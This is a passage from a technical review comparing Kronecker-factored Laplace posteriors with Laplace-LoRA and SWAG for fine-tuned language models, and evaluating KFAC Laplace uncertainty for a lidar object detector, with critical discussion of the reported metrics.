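For RoBERTa, the two posteriors performed almost identically. For LLaMA2-7B on ARC-Easy, Kronecker factors clearly improved calibration, especially with the larger R. On OpenBookQA, with a different choice of A and B, they lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.042 but raised the NLL from 0.664 to 0.671.

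These comparisons used the same rule to choose λ, but a diagonal matrix can distort the marginal likelihood by overstating how many directions the data determine. Part of the diagonal posterior's higher ECE on ARC-Easy may therefore come from a wrong posterior width, which a search on validation data could correct. Dubovik and colleagues also used different software libraries for the two curvature matrices, which may have introduced other differences.

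Which weights were treated as uncertain mattered much more than the shape of their covariance. With a 64 × 64 R, the Kronecker posterior had an accuracy of 82.0% and an NLL of 0.53 on ARC-Easy when A and B came from the pretrained weights, compared with 40.4% and 1.28 when A and B were random. Most of this difference comes from the fine-tuned model itself, since a model restricted to random directions can't learn the task well.

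The next table compares Laplace-LoRA with two posteriors over a 64 × 64 R. The entries show the NLL before and after averaging over the posterior.

| Posterior | Stored numbers | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.6 million | 0.99 → 0.65 | 1.26 → 0.49 | 3.28 → 0.88 |
| Kronecker Laplace over R | 1.8 million | 1.16 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.53 | 1.30 → 0.97 |
| SWAG over R | 6.4 million | 0.91 → 0.74 | 0.97 → 0.60 | 1.97 → 1.46 |

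The smaller Kronecker posterior comes close to Laplace-LoRA with about a third of the storage. It also has a lower NLL than SWAG on all three tasks, the reverse of the earlier result by Maddox and colleagues. However, Dubovik and colleagues used SWAG's standard factor of ½ for the covariance but fitted the Laplace posterior's width to each model through λ. The SWAG models had also trained for longer and were more overconfident to begin with on two of the three tasks. Without tuning SWAG's scale too, we can't tell whether the Kronecker covariance has a better shape or just a better width.

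### Object detection

In *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested KFAC Laplace on a detector that finds cars and other objects in laser scans for autonomous driving. The detector describes each object by a box with nine numbers for its position, size, direction and velocity. With about 97 boxes per scan, exact linearised prediction requires about 876 backward passes. Zhang and colleagues instead drew ten small random steps from the posterior, ran the detector with its weights shifted by each step, and divided the change in its output by the step size. This cut the time per scan from 10.6 seconds to 0.54.

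Zhang and colleagues call a box uncertain if its variance is above the average for all boxes. Multiplying the posterior's covariance by a constant changes every variance and the average by the same factor, so it doesn't change which boxes are uncertain. The test therefore depends on the covariance's shape and not its scale, which makes it unusually fair to methods with untuned scales. The balance between prior and curvature could still matter, but they describe no prior precision, only the inverse of the Fisher matrix.

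The table shows how often each method marked a box as uncertain, for boxes that overlapped well with the true box and for boxes that did not. The paper reports the first percentage. The second is calculated from the paper's other scores, assuming that all the scores cover the same boxes.

| Method | Time per scan | Inaccurate boxes called uncertain | Accurate boxes called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
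| Dropout, ten runs | 0.53 s | 9% | 6% |
| KFAC, exact linearised prediction | 10.6 s | 14% | 33% |
| KFAC, ten small steps | 0.54 s | 40% | 36% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their method labels far more of the inaccurate boxes as uncertain than the other two do. But it also labels 36% of the accurate boxes as uncertain, so it is only slightly better than chance. Exact linearised prediction is worse than chance, since it labels accurate boxes as uncertain more than twice as often as inaccurate ones. The two KFAC methods estimate the same variances, so the large gap between them suggests that the ten-step estimate is inaccurate. Rounding error may contribute, because the steps are multiplied by only 0.0000001.

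These results used a posterior over the detector's output layers only. When Zhang and colleagues included the whole network, the method flagged 33% of inaccurate boxes and about 25% of accurate ones as uncertain, a clearer separation. The Kronecker factors for the whole network took up 651 megabytes, compared with 173 for the output layers and 35 for the detector itself. The benefit also depended on having enough data to estimate the curvature. With factors computed from 10% of the training set, the method flagged about 37% of both kinds of box as uncertain.
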